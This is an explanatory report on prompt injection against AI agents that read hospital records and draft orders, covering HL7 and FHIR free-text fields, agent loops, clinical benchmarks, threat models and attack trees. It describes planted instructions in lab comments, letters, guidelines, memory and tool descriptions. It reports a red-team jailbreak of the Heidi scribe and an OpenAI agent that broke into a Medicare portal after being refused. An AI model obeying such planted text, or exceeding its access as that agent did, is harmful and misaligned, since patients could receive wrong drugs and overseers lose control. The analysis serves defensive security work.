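# Prompt injection against AI agents connected to medical devices and clinical data systems

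## How clinical messages reach an AI agent and how its actions reach patients

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone without authority over a language model puts text into the model's input and the model treats it as an instruction. In a hospital, the text could be in a patient's message, a scanned letter or the comment under a laboratory result.

The damage such text can do depends on what the model can reach. A chatbot only answers, while an agent is a language model that can also call software tools, such as a record query or an order form, and act on the results. Researchers have built agents that search patient charts and write drug orders, and some of the equipment used to carry out such orders takes its settings over a network. A line typed by a laboratory technician could therefore affect the fluid entering a patient's vein, although the path between them includes people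 and ordinary software at several points.

### The record and the messages that feed it

An electronic health record (EHR) system holds patients' charts and lets clinicians place orders. Much of the information in a chart comes from the laboratory, the radiology department and the pharmacy, which typically run their own software, often from different vendors. These systems exchange messages, and the older standard for them, HL7 v2 from the standards body Health Level Seven (HL7), is still very common. *HL7 Data Interfaces in Medical Environments* (Haselhorst, 2017) describes how moving a patient to another room triggers an admission, discharge and transfer message (ADT), ordering a test or drug triggers an order message (ORM), and finishing a test produces an observation result (ORU).

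In most cases the message goes first to an interface engine, a program that converts it into the form each receiving system expects and forwards it to all of them. A remark that one technician types can therefore end up in several places. (HL7 v2 has no authentication of its own, so the message alone does not prove who sent it.)

Here is an invented potassium result, cut down to five lines. HL7 calls each line a segment.

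```
MSH|^~\&|LABSYS|NORTHLAB|EHR|NORTHHOSP|20261005081500||ORU^R01^ORU_R01|MSG00417|P|2.5.1
PID|1||884213^^^NORTHHOSP^PI||Example^Ann||19580312|F
OBR|1||L55120|2823-3^Potassium^LN|||20261005074000
OBX|1|NM|2823-3^Potassium^LN||5.6|mmol/L|3.5-5.1|H|||F
NTE|1|L|Specimen slightly haemolysed. Suggest repeat.
```

Vertical bars separate the fields, and carets separate the parts of a field. The code 2823-3 comes from LOINC, a shared catalogue of laboratory tests.

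| Segment | What it carries here | Coded or constrained parts | Parts that accept free wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSH, header | Sending and receiving systems, time, message type, HL7 version | Nearly everything | Very little |
| PID, patient | Hospital number, name, date of birth, sex | Number, date, sex | Name and, where present, address |
| OBR, report header | The test that the report answers, time of the specimen | Test code, time | The readable name of the test |
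| OBX, result | Potassium, 5.6 mmol/L, normal range, "H" for high, "F" for final | Test code, unit, flag, status, and the value when its type is numeric | The value, when its type is text |
| NTE, comment | The laboratory's remark | "L", for a comment from the laboratory | The whole comment |

The OBR line looks redundant in so short a message, but HL7 requires it at the head of every result report.

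A receiving system can check that a date is a date and that a test code is on a list, but it has no comparable check for the meaning of a comment. HL7 defines the comment as formatted text, and HL7's *FT*, a draft page on that data type, sets no limit on its length. The segment also has a field for the identity of the person who entered the comment, which HL7 intends as an audit trail, but the field is optional. The invented message omits it, so a reader can tell that the comment came from the laboratory but not who entered it.

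Other segments can also contain free text. *DHCW HL7 2.5.1 ORU_R01* (Williams, 2023), the NHS Wales specification for result messages, allows any number of comment segments after the patient, the order and the result. It also allows a remark beside the patient's telephone number, and gives the example of a request not to call after 8pm. The result value can be prose as well. The second field of the OBX segment gives the value's type ("NM" means a number), and *HL7 OBX Segment*, a reference page from the interface software maker Rhapsody, lists a length of up to 65,536 characters for the value field.

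Some results appear only in the comment. Elation Health instructs senders of radiology and transcription results to put the result in the comment segment and write "See Comments" where the value would go, according to *ORU RAD OBX*, a help page on connecting to the company's EHR. Software that ignored comments would have no report to show.

The potassium result is a similar case on a smaller scale. "Haemolysed" means that red blood cells burst in the sample. Those cells hold a lot of potassium, so the reading may be higher than the true level in the patient's blood. A clinician or an agent reading the 5.6 without the comment would lack information relevant to deciding what to do next.

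### The same result in FHIR

Agents mostly meet clinical data in a newer HL7 standard, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, describe it as a collection of typed resources that programs exchange over the web. Each resource is a self-contained document in JSON, a text format made of labelled values, and resources refer to one another, so that a chart forms a graph. A laboratory result becomes an Observation, which points to a Patient. The potassium result looks roughly like this, with some required detail left out for length:

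```
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "id": "k-0417",
  "status": "final",
  "code": {"coding": [{"code": "2823-3", "display": "Potassium"}]},
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/884213"},
  "effectiveDateTime": "2026-10-05T07:40:00Z",
  "valueQuantity": {"value": 5.6, "unit": "mmol/L"},
  "interpretation": [{"coding": [{"code": "H"}]}],
  "referenceRange": [{"low": {"value": 3.5}, "high": {"value": 5.1}}],
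  "note": [{"text": "Specimen slightly haemolysed. Suggest repeat."}]
}
```

Every value now has a label, so a program can find the potassium without counting vertical bars. The comment appears word for word under "note". FHIR has fields for the note's author and time, but again both are optional.

FHIR also lets hospitals vary in how they record data. Two sites can represent the same clinical fact with different resource types, fields or codes, as Knorr and colleagues point out, and optional fields may be filled at one site and empty at another. Their agent therefore uses one tool to fetch all of a patient's resources of a given type, then prints samples to find where the hospital keeps the information it needs. This seems a sensible way to get correct answers, but it also means the agent may read text irrelevant to the question.

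### The agent's loop

A language model on its own produces text and does nothing else. To make an agent of it, engineers put it inside a loop that an ordinary program runs. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, a set of 100 test tasks that Stanford researchers adapted from real consultations between physicians, set out their loop in enough detail to follow:

1. The program sends the model a short description of its role, the clinician's task, the history of the run so far and a list of the available tools with their arguments.
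2. The model may reason for a while, and then emits one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, for example to search for patient 884213's results under the code 2823-3.
3. The program carries out the call on the FHIR server and appends whatever comes back to the history.
4. The program invokes the model again with the longer history. When a reply contains no tool call, the program takes it as the final answer and stops.

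Clinical text enters the model's input in step 3. The number, the test code and the comment arrive as one string, in the same history as the clinician's task. The string keeps its labels, and the program marks it as tool output. A model can learn to take such marks into account, but no rule in this loop forces it to treat a note's text as information rather than instructions.

An agent can take in a lot of clinical data during one task. PhysicianBench tasks take 27 tool calls on average. In one run that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency has sent a message through the patient portal about worsening symptoms. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, first retrieved her demographic details, 20 diagnoses, 13 medication orders, 50 laboratory results, 50 vital-sign entries and 16 entries of social history. It then misidentified the type of her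 disease and recommended a drug she did not need. Its written plan included an urgent cardiology referral that it never placed. The agent made these errors without being attacked, so a bad order alone is weak evidence of an injection.

### What clinical agents can read and write

An agent can only do what its tools allow, so its tool list shows what an attacker might gain. Two Stanford benchmarks have public tool lists. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), the earlier of the two, has 300 tasks written by clinicians, most of them single steps such as looking up one laboratory value or placing one order. *PhysicianBench* has longer tasks and more tools.

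| | MedAgentBench | PhysicianBench |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tools | 9 | 14 |
| Reads | Patient details, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders, procedures | The same, plus social history, clinical notes and existing requests for tests or referrals |
| Writes | Vital signs, medication orders, requests for tests or referrals | Medication orders, requests for tests or referrals, appointments, messages, files |
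| Longest run | 8 rounds | 100 steps |
| Fate of an order | The server acknowledges it and discards it | The server stores it in that task's own copy of the record |

Clinical notes are the largest addition to what the agent reads, because they are entirely prose. Several of PhysicianBench's tools also accept free text from the agent. The medication tool takes the drug's name and frequency as text, the message tool takes a recipient and a message body, and the file tool takes any content. Clinicians or other agents can later read whatever the agent writes through these tools.

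Neither benchmark connects to a working hospital. Each PhysicianBench task runs on its own isolated server. Ghafouri (2026) notes in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* that the MedAgentBench server acknowledges orders but does not save them, so the orders are only proposals.

It is harder to establish what agents do on hospital wards in late 2026. Ghafouri writes that clinical agents "now work inside electronic health records", where they retrieve laboratory results, record vital signs and order drugs, tests and referrals. But at least three of the four works cited for that sentence are benchmarks, including MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench. That makes it poor evidence of what any hospital has switched on, though it is good evidence of what agents can do through standard FHIR interfaces. Benchmark scores also give some reason to doubt that hospitals should let agents order drugs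 unsupervised. GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models that Liu and colleagues tested, completed 46% of the tasks, and it completed only 28% in all three attempts. Newer models may well do better, but it still seems more reasonable to assume that an agent drafts orders for a clinician to sign than that it places them alone.

### From an order to an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers fluid into a patient's body at a controlled rate. *Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations* (O'Brien, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how these pumps connect to the rest of a hospital. The guide is eight years old and individual products differ, but its outline is enough to show how an order reaches the bedside.

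Every pump of this kind holds a drug library, a file that lists medications and fluids with their dosages, dosing limits and flow rates. Hospital pharmacists may help maintain the library, and biomedical engineers usually manage its distribution. A hospital's pump server sends the library to the pumps, collects data on their use and delivers software updates. The library is the same for every patient, so a change to it can affect many people at once.

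A patient's pump settings come from that patient's order. Some pumps have a feature called auto-programming, which lets them receive prescription information and send a record of the treatment back to the EHR. In NIST's design, all of this information passes through the pump server. The pumps sit in a separate zone of the network, and firewalls block their access to everything else. An agent with EHR tools therefore cannot connect directly to a pump in such a design and can affect it only through an order.

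Before an order reaches the pump, a physician normally signs it and a pharmacist reviews it. At the bedside, a nurse typically scans the patient's wristband, the drug and the pump, compares the settings on the pump's screen with the order, and starts the infusion. Without auto-programming, the nurse enters the rate by hand. The pump can also warn about or refuse a dose outside the limits in its drug library. Those limits are set for each drug, and the library does not normally contain the patient's latest blood results, so a standard dose of potassium would pass even if the patient should have none.

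### The potassium example

Suppose a hospital has an agent review the morning's results for Ann Example, the patient in the invented message, and prepare any orders she needs. The agent can search her chart, and the search returns the comments along with the numbers. It can draft medication orders, including one for intravenous potassium. A draft waits in the EHR until a physician signs it. The agent cannot sign orders, and it has no tool that connects to the pump.

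Her potassium is 5.6 mmol/L, above the laboratory's range of 3.5 to 5.1. Doctors give potassium to patients who have too little. In a patient who already has too much, more can disturb the heart's rhythm, and a large or fast intravenous dose can stop the heart. The agent should therefore not order potassium, and should probably request a second sample, given the remark about haemolysis.

MedAgentBench includes a similar task, in which the agent checks a patient's potassium and orders an oral replacement if the level is low. In Ann Example's case, the level is high, so any potassium order is an error. The drug is also delivered into a vein by a pump rather than taken by mouth, which leaves less time to notice the error.

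## What counts as prompt injection in clinical text

The model might order potassium for Ann Example because someone planted an instruction in her chart, because someone changed her potassium result from 5.6 to 2.6, or because it misread a correct result. The hospital would need to know which, because a filter for planted instructions would not catch a false laboratory value.

### The definition

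The software developer Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of the attack. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to output a fixed phrase instead, and GPT-3 followed it, even when Goodside warned in the request that the text might contain such a trick.

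In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text where an application is likely to retrieve it, such as on a web page or in an email, and an innocent user's request later brings it into the model's input. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most early work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, among other systems. When the assistant could read the page open in a user's browser, instructions on the page affected it even if the user could not see them. A patient's chart is well suited to this attack because many people write in it and the clinician asking the question may have read very little of it.

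*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, gives a formal version. The model's input is a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. Here s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is everything else, including retrieved documents and the output of tools. The model should follow s and u and treat d strictly as data. An attacker inserts a text x into u, which makes the injection direct, or into d, which makes it indirect. The attacker writes x so that the model treats it as an instruction with high authority and produces a response R that breaks the rules in s or defeats the intent of u. A yes-or-no test, JUDGE(R, O), decides whether R achieves the attacker's objective O in violation of the system's policy. The attacker then looks for

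$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(\mathcal{T}(C,x))}\left[\mathrm{JUDGE}(R,O)=\mathrm{True}\right]$$

This expression gives the highest success rate that any text of k tokens can reach. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, V is the model's full set of tokens, and 𝒯(C, x) is the context after the insertion. The expression includes a probability because a model can reply differently to the same input.

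Some clinical writing defines prompt injection more narrowly. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as input that the model takes for instructions and that overrides the developer's own. This excludes some attacks that the formal definition covers. For example, a planted comment could make an agent leave an abnormal result out of a summary, defeating the clinician's request without overriding the developer's instructions.

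When a clinician copies a paragraph from a patient's email into the agent's prompt, an injection in that paragraph is hard to classify as direct or indirect. It is direct by position because the text is now part of u, but indirect by authorship because the clinician is the victim rather than the attacker. Greshake and colleagues call such cases user-driven. They matter because a system that trusts everything in the user's message will also trust the pasted paragraph.

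Injected text can change the content of the work the user asked for (within-task manipulation), for example by removing the remark about haemolysis from a summary of Ann Example's results. It can also make the agent do something the user didn't ask for (outside-task manipulation), such as sending out another patient's record. The agent can do this and still write a correct summary, so a correct summary is weak evidence that nothing else happened.

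### Other causes of the same wrong order

| Cause | How it could lead to a potassium order for Ann Example |
|---|---|
| Indirect injection | Someone places a direction to order potassium in the comment under her result, and the agent follows it |
| Data falsification | Someone changes 5.6 to 2.6, and the agent responds sensibly to a low reading |
| Jailbreaking | A clinician talks the agent past a rule that forbids it to draft intravenous potassium |
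| Model error | The agent reads 5.6 as low |
| Exceeding its authority unprompted | The agent cannot sign its mistaken draft, so it finds another way to get the order through |

Goh and colleagues treat jailbreaking as related to prompt injection but distinct. They describe it as a user getting around a model's safeguards with techniques such as role-play or a claim that the request is fictional. The distinction is real, but some definitions don't maintain it. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues counted users who circumvented content restrictions as prompt injectors, and *SoK*'s definition covers any user whose text makes the model break the system prompt. For a hospital, it is probably more useful to ask whether the person who wrote the text is also the person at risk from it.

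Two other terms are easy to confuse with entries in the table. Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data, so the damage exists before the hospital installs the model, whereas data falsification changes the chart that a sound model reads. Goh and colleagues use "excessive agency" to mean giving a model more permissions than its job requires. This doesn't cause a wrong order by itself, but it makes everything in the table more dangerous.

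### A referral letter, a guideline and a portal message

A cardiologist writes "stop the anticoagulant" (a drug that slows blood clotting) in a letter to a patient's family doctor. If the family doctor asks the agent to summarise the letter, the agent should report the recommendation without changing the prescription. If the doctor asks it to carry out the letter's recommendations, it should draft an order to stop the drug. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *The Devil is in the Context*, using a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to an address. That request is content when the user wants a summary, but a command when the user has told the agent to do what the document asks.

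If the doctor asks only for a summary and the agent drafts a stop order based on the cardiologist's note, the agent has treated someone else's text as an instruction, just as in an injection. It seems best to call this a model error, since the formal definition requires an attacker who wrote the text for that purpose, and the cardiologist was not attacking anyone. The patient can come to the same harm either way. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that retrieved text had already triggered unwanted behaviour by accident.

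If a stranger forges the letter word for word, an agent that summarises it faithfully will report a recommendation that no cardiologist made. This is data falsification, and it would deceive a human reader too. If the agent also drafts the order, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection.

Classification is harder when the doctor has asked the agent to carry out the instructions in a letter. If a stranger wrote the letter, the agent does what the doctor requested but lets the stranger determine a prescription, which the doctor never intended. This still fits the definition of prompt injection because the result defeats the intent of the request. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would fail here, since the doctor told it to follow the letter. Checking who sent the letter would help.

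A false guideline that states the wrong dose without commanding anything is data falsification rather than prompt injection, because an agent that drafts an order at that dose has followed the clinician and relied on a false fact. Grammar doesn't reliably separate the two, since real guidelines often use the imperative ("give 10 mg twice daily"). A better test is to imagine a reader who treats everything in the chart as evidence and takes orders only from the clinician. Text that would mislead this reader is falsification, while text that does harm only if an agent obeys it is injection. An instruction for AI systems to omit a drug's warnings from their summaries would not affect this reader, so it is injection even if it appears in the same guideline as the false dose.

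Suppose a patient writes "mark this urgent" in a portal message, and a clinic's agent sorts the messages. The agent can reasonably report the request, and flag the message as urgent if the symptoms justify it. Even if the agent sets the flag merely because the message told it to, most patients who write this are addressing a nurse and are not attackers. A patient who knows that an agent sorts the messages and words the request to steer it is attempting an injection, however understandable the motive. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a close parallel, in which a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV to win a recommendation from the employer's agent.

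The clinic's rules can also change the answer. If the clinic lets patients set the priority of their messages, "mark this urgent" is a legitimate command. If it has never decided whether they can, the JUDGE in the formal definition has no policy to apply.

A definition of prompt injection that depends on intent is hard for engineers to use, because neither the agent nor the hospital can observe intent. Intent matters when a hospital investigates an incident or considers whether someone committed a crime. For system design, it makes more sense to ignore intent and ask whether a person's text can trigger an action that the person has no authority to trigger. This test covers the anxious patient, the misread cardiologist and the forger.

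### The Heidi scribe

Heidi is an Australian-made AI scribe that writes up clinical notes. According to the Otago Daily Times, 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff in New Zealand's emergency departments use it. The US security testing company Mindgard reported that it had "jailbroken" Heidi only by typing prompts, including one asking it to rewrite its own system prompt. Heidi's responses then used the name "Nexus" and included medical diagnoses, a recipe for methamphetamine, advice on making bombs and a guide for doctors on stealing a patient's identity. Mindgard claimed that "a technically savvy clinician" could plausibly do the same.

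Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, replied that "nothing" could happen to users, because a user would have to deliberately carry out a multi-step manipulation in their own session and then choose to act on the output. He called this a known property of language models and said the company had identified the problem and fixes for it before Mindgard made contact. Health NZ, the public health service, called the issue minor and confined to an isolated test session. It said the test put no patient information at risk and had no connection to its systems.

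This case meets the formal definition of direct injection, because the testers' text displaced the developer's instructions. "Jailbreak" still seems the better word, because the same people wrote the text, received the output and would have had to act on it. The replies are convincing about patient data and other users, but Welsh's "nothing" goes too far. Mindgard's Jim Nightingale had described a different danger, in which doctors trust a scribe's diagnosis because their institution approved the tool. That could harm a patient even if no data leaked. But a doctor would also have to defeat the safeguards first, so the danger is probably small.

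The test does not show whether a patient's words in the consulting room, or a letter that someone adds to the notes, could have a similar effect. Either would be an indirect injection, and Welsh's point about deliberate users would not apply.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and was assigned to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed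 patient-level records.

Nothing on the public record points to injected text in OpenAI's Medicare incident. OpenAI wrote in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. So the agent sent the instructions, and the server failed to treat its input as data. *OpenAI’s Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (Robinson, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's remark that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" and reports that, according to the company, the task was part of an internal evaluation.

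OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that this was an accidental use of agents "to do things that were not intended", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said the models had accessed government sites in ways nobody had directed, according to *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak* in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, which cites the Guardian.

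This evidence comes mainly from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the incident reflects on it. But blaming a hostile outsider would have been less embarrassing for the company, and it did not do so. The incident therefore most likely belongs in the last row of the table, as an agent exceeding its authority unprompted, which even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have prevented.

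### Why models have trouble telling instructions from data

There is a well-known argument that a language model cannot reliably separate the two. Applied to clinical text, it runs as follows:

1. The model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens.
2. Clinical data are full of legitimate directives.
3. The wording of a directive therefore does not reveal whether its writer has authority.
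4. So a model that goes by wording will sometimes follow the wrong people or ignore the right ones.

Language models differ from older software with a similar weakness because they take their input as a single sequence. A program that builds a database query by pasting in a username can run a command that someone typed in place of a name, an attack called SQL injection. Programmers prevent it by sending the command and the username separately, so that the database never interprets the name as a command. Willison hoped for a language model with separate inputs for instructions and data. One OpenAI model of the time already had them, but injection through the data input still worked. By April 2023 he considered the separation extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve on the architectures then in use.

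Quotation marks were not a solution either. Goodside proposed passing the data as a quoted JSON string, and another programmer found a text that appeared to get through regardless. A comment in a FHIR resource is also a quoted JSON string, so the tidy label "note" gives no guarantee. (These trials used GPT-3 and say little about how often a current model would fail.)

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attributes the problem to attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the others, because it does not distinguish instructions from untrusted data. This is true of the architecture, but trained models can learn to respond differently to text inside certain markers. As of 2024, they did not do so reliably. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) examined nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for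 this separation. Putting instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message did not make the models keep the two separate. Neither rewriting prompts nor further training made the separation reliable while keeping the models useful.

Ordinary clinical data contains directives, such as "Suggest repeat" in Ann Example's result. Referral letters and discharge summaries exist largely to tell the next clinician what to do. An agent that discarded every such sentence would be safe from many injections but would lose much of the information that makes it useful.

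The argument is strongest where it moves to authority. The genuine letter and the forgery contain the same words, so a filter that checks only the words must treat them the same way. However it is trained, it will either admit the forgery or block the cardiologist's letter. This argument has most force when the attacker can write like a doctor. Many real injections are cruder. A laboratory comment containing a request to an AI system for another patient's record looks nothing like normal clinical prose, and a filter has a fair chance of catching it.

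### What training and labels would have to achieve

A model need not rely on wording. Developers can train it to rank its sources, and the surrounding software can label each piece of text with its origin.

Researchers have also changed model architecture to separate instructions from data. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data, so that the same word enters the model in a different form depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Models with this change separated the two better, even without dedicated safety training, so engineers can alter the design that feeds a model all its text as one undifferentiated sequence. But the method has only two classes of text, while a chart contains text from cardiologists, laboratories, patients and strangers, and each source should influence the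 model to a different degree. The method also needs another program to decide which class each token belongs to.

Ranking would have to handle delegation, where the model is told to follow instructions in lower-ranked text. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) tests a way of marking text as data inside the model. In every attack that still succeeded, the developer had explicitly told the model to use the data as instructions. A further probe told the model to follow a procedure in the data but never produce a certain string, which the procedure called for. Results split four to two across six nearly identical versions. The clinical equivalent would be an ordinary request such as "carry out the cardiologist's recommendations, but ask me before you change the anticoagulant". The method's training data contained no rules for such conflicts, so the result does not show that a model cannot learn them. A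 successful ranking would have to respect such limits consistently, still use low-ranked text as evidence, and withstand text written to defeat it.

Labels would have to identify the true author of a text, and the system that delivered it may be a poor proxy. Neither HL7 v2 nor FHIR requires a comment to name its author. The label would also have to survive copying. If a nurse pastes a patient's message into a progress note, the words appear under the nurse's name. Chang and colleagues describe how a planted rule that an agent saves in its memory can return in a later session as trusted guidance. They also stress that an instruction is not authorised just because its source is trusted.

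*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes that software outside the model should enforce authority and refuse high-impact actions when the origin of an instruction is unclear. In a hospital with many unsigned comments, that software could refuse many actions. It would refuse fewer if the rule depended on the action as well as the source. For example, a hospital could let a comment from its laboratory prompt the agent to draft a repeat potassium test, but never to order potassium. The agent could then act on "Suggest repeat" without anyone establishing which technician typed it, since a forged version would lead to little more than an extra blood sample for Ann Example.

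## Who can place text in front of the agent

Prompt injection is mainly useful to people who can write text the agent reads and who want it to do something they cannot do themselves. For example, a technician who can comment on a patient's potassium result cannot order drugs, but an agent that reads the comment can draft an order. A hospital building a threat model (an account of what it wants to protect, who might attack it and how) therefore has to compare each person's permissions with the agent's.

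*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) considers three goals an attacker of a clinical agent might have: intervening in medical procedures, leaking patient records and disrupting access to the system. Different attackers are likely to care about different goals.

| Attacker | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or relative | A portal account, or a letter that the clinic will file | A prescription, an earlier appointment, another person's record |
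| Outsider | A fax number, or a web page that the agent retrieves | Records to sell, or disruption to support a ransom demand |
| Hospital or laboratory employee | An ordinary login | Orders or records beyond the employee's own permissions, with someone else's name on them |
| Intruder on the network | Control of one computer, or an unguarded network socket | False results, and actions that appear to come from a clinician's agent |
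| Supplier, or someone who has broken into one | A tool or reference source that the hospital already uses | The same effect at every hospital that uses it |

The table omits the clinician who uses the agent, because direct injection offers little to a doctor who can already order potassium without it. It becomes more useful if the agent has wider access than its user, for example because every copy of the agent logs in through one shared account that can open any chart.

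### Messages, letters and images from outside

Anyone with a portal account can write to the clinic, and so can a relative with shared access or someone who has the patient's password. An agent that sorts the inbox reads each message before a nurse or doctor does, and may have changed the message's priority or drafted a reply by the time they open it.

More people can reach the agent by sending a letter. Hospitals that accept referrals by fax have no reliable proof of who sent them, and staff also scan papers that patients bring from other clinics. A clinician who opens the letter may not see everything the agent reads. The clinician sees an image of the page, while the agent often gets text, either from software that recognises characters in a scan or from a PDF's text layer, which can contain words that do not appear on the visible page. Printing and rescanning the letter would remove the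 hidden layer, but recognition software may still pick up print too small or faint for a busy reader to notice.

Some models take images directly and can read any words in them. The words might be on a label in a patient's photograph of a rash, or in the corner of a scan that another hospital supplied on a disc. The patient, the imaging staff and anyone who handled the file in transit can all add text this way. A radiologist would see large lettering across a lung, but a doctor looking at a rash has little reason to read the small print on a tube of cream beside it.

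### Results and alarms

Laboratories, radiology departments and pharmacies can all write in the free-text fields of HL7 v2 messages, as can outside laboratories that test samples for the hospital. Whether a clinician sees the text depends on the EHR's display. A table of a week's potassium results may have room only for numbers and flags, with each comment behind an icon or on another screen. A doctor checking the trend could easily miss a comment that an agent receives every time it fetches the result.

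Messages from monitors, pumps and other devices leave less room for an injection because they consist mostly of numbers and codes. They can still contain text written by nurses, biomedical engineers or the manufacturer, such as a device's name, an alarm label or patient details typed at the bedside. Staff see the alarm on the device's screen but rarely look at the message the device sends to other systems. An attacker who controls a monitor would probably find it easier to report a false heart rate than to fit an instruction into an alarm label.

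### Guidelines, memory and tool descriptions

An agent may look up a guideline before it drafts an order. If the guideline comes from the hospital's own collection, the staff who maintain that collection and the publishers who supply it can change the text. If the agent searches the open web, anyone who can get a page into the search results can put text in front of the agent. The clinician usually sees the agent's answer and perhaps a link, but not the passage the agent read. An attacker who plants text in a guideline doesn't need to know any patient's name, since the text will reach the agent whenever it looks up that subject.

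Only the agent writes directly to its stored memory. But it may save notes based on anything it has read, so a patient or a stranger can write to memory indirectly. Nagaraja and Bahsi, who discuss memory as part of the software that coordinates the agent's tasks, think attackers will often need internal access to corrupt it. That seems to understate the risk for an agent that chooses what to save, because it could save a planted rule itself, as in the case Chang and colleagues described. Clinicians may have no screen for inspecting these notes.

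Of the text an agent reads, tool descriptions are the least visible to clinicians. Each one describes what a tool does and when the model should use it. An outside supplier may have written the description and may be able to change it after the hospital has approved the tool. The model processes the description before any clinical data and relies on it to use the tool. A hospital could reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of each description and reviewing every change.

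### One branch of an attack tree

Nagaraja and Bahsi connect entry points to goals with attack trees, diagrams that put an attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. Some steps are alternatives; for others, the attacker must complete all of them. Their example is a model of a healthcare system rather than a working one. It has a web application for users, a store of patient records, outside services such as translation, and an agent that plans tasks and calls the other parts.

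Their March 2026 paper works out only one goal in detail, intervening in medical procedures. Five kinds of attack lead to it: prompt injection, taking over a user's session, interfering with the agent's tasks, tampering with the model, and altering traffic between the user and the web application. One path under prompt injection goes through a reference source:

1. The system takes in text from an outside knowledge base without cleaning it.
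2. The attacker hides an instruction in otherwise ordinary material in that knowledge base.
3. A user's question leads the agent to retrieve the material, and the model follows the instruction.
4. The agent recommends a drug that the patient should not have.

For Ann Example, the drug in step 4 would be potassium. According to the paper, step 1 also lets an attacker poison the knowledge base, for example with a false dose. Stripping out instructions would not remove the false dose, but controlling who can edit the knowledge base would help against both attacks.

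The paper's risk scores are the product of two ratings from 1 to 5, one for likelihood and one for impact. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness has the highest score, 20 (4 × 5). Corrupted medication recommendations score 16, unauthorised procedures 12, and contamination of one patient's care with another's information 9. The ratings are judgments, and the plan is to check them with clinicians and security specialists, so the scores are better for ranking risks than for estimating how often each will occur.

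The ranking also may not apply to a hospital ward. The likelihood of 4 for misdiagnosis is based on direct injection, which is considered easy because it requires only user access. On a ward, the users are clinicians, and the people with a motive to inject text mostly have to do it indirectly. For indirect injection, the tree requires the attacker to compromise the channel that carries prompts, for example with a stolen account, a leaked access key or a malicious user, but a stranger could inject text without any of these by faxing a letter.

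The scale for likelihood has a similar problem, since it describes an attack that requires insider access as "extremely unlikely". A large hospital has thousands of insiders, and the technician who comments on a potassium result is one of them. (The authors do rate some attacks as more likely when an insider carries them out, so they don't apply this description consistently.)

### Why HL7 v2 leaves security to other systems

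If nothing protects the message in transit, an intruder on the hospital's network could put text in the potassium comment without logging in to the laboratory's software. HL7 v2 does not provide this protection. Version 2.9 is "largely silent" about authentication and confidentiality, according to its introductory chapter, which HL7 quotes on a page about the need to update it. The chapter assumes that the sending and receiving applications will handle both, and it specifies no encryption method. The standard also has no general electronic signature to prove where clinical data came from and prevent later changes. According to HL7, this text has not changed since version 2.5.

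HL7 left encryption out of the v2 standard by design. HL7's *Implementation FAQ:Encryption and Security* collects emails in which standards developers explain why. In 2007 Glen Marshall wrote that HL7's security committee assumed encryption would happen in a layer below the message. HL7 v2 messages usually travel over MLLP, a thin wrapper with no encryption, but a hospital can run MLLP inside TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web pages, without altering the message. If HL7 instead encrypted parts of each message, it would also have to define how systems exchange keys and establish trust, and Marshall doubted that its volunteers could take on the extra work.

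This is a reasonable way to design a standard, but it lets a hospital follow HL7 v2 exactly and still send every result in plain text. Another body, Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), publishes rules for using such standards together. Its rules require TLS for HL7 v2 unless the local administration decides that its network gives equivalent protection. A hospital may overestimate that protection. IHE originally made the exception for the heavy traffic of radiology images.

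### The Pestilential Protocol demonstration

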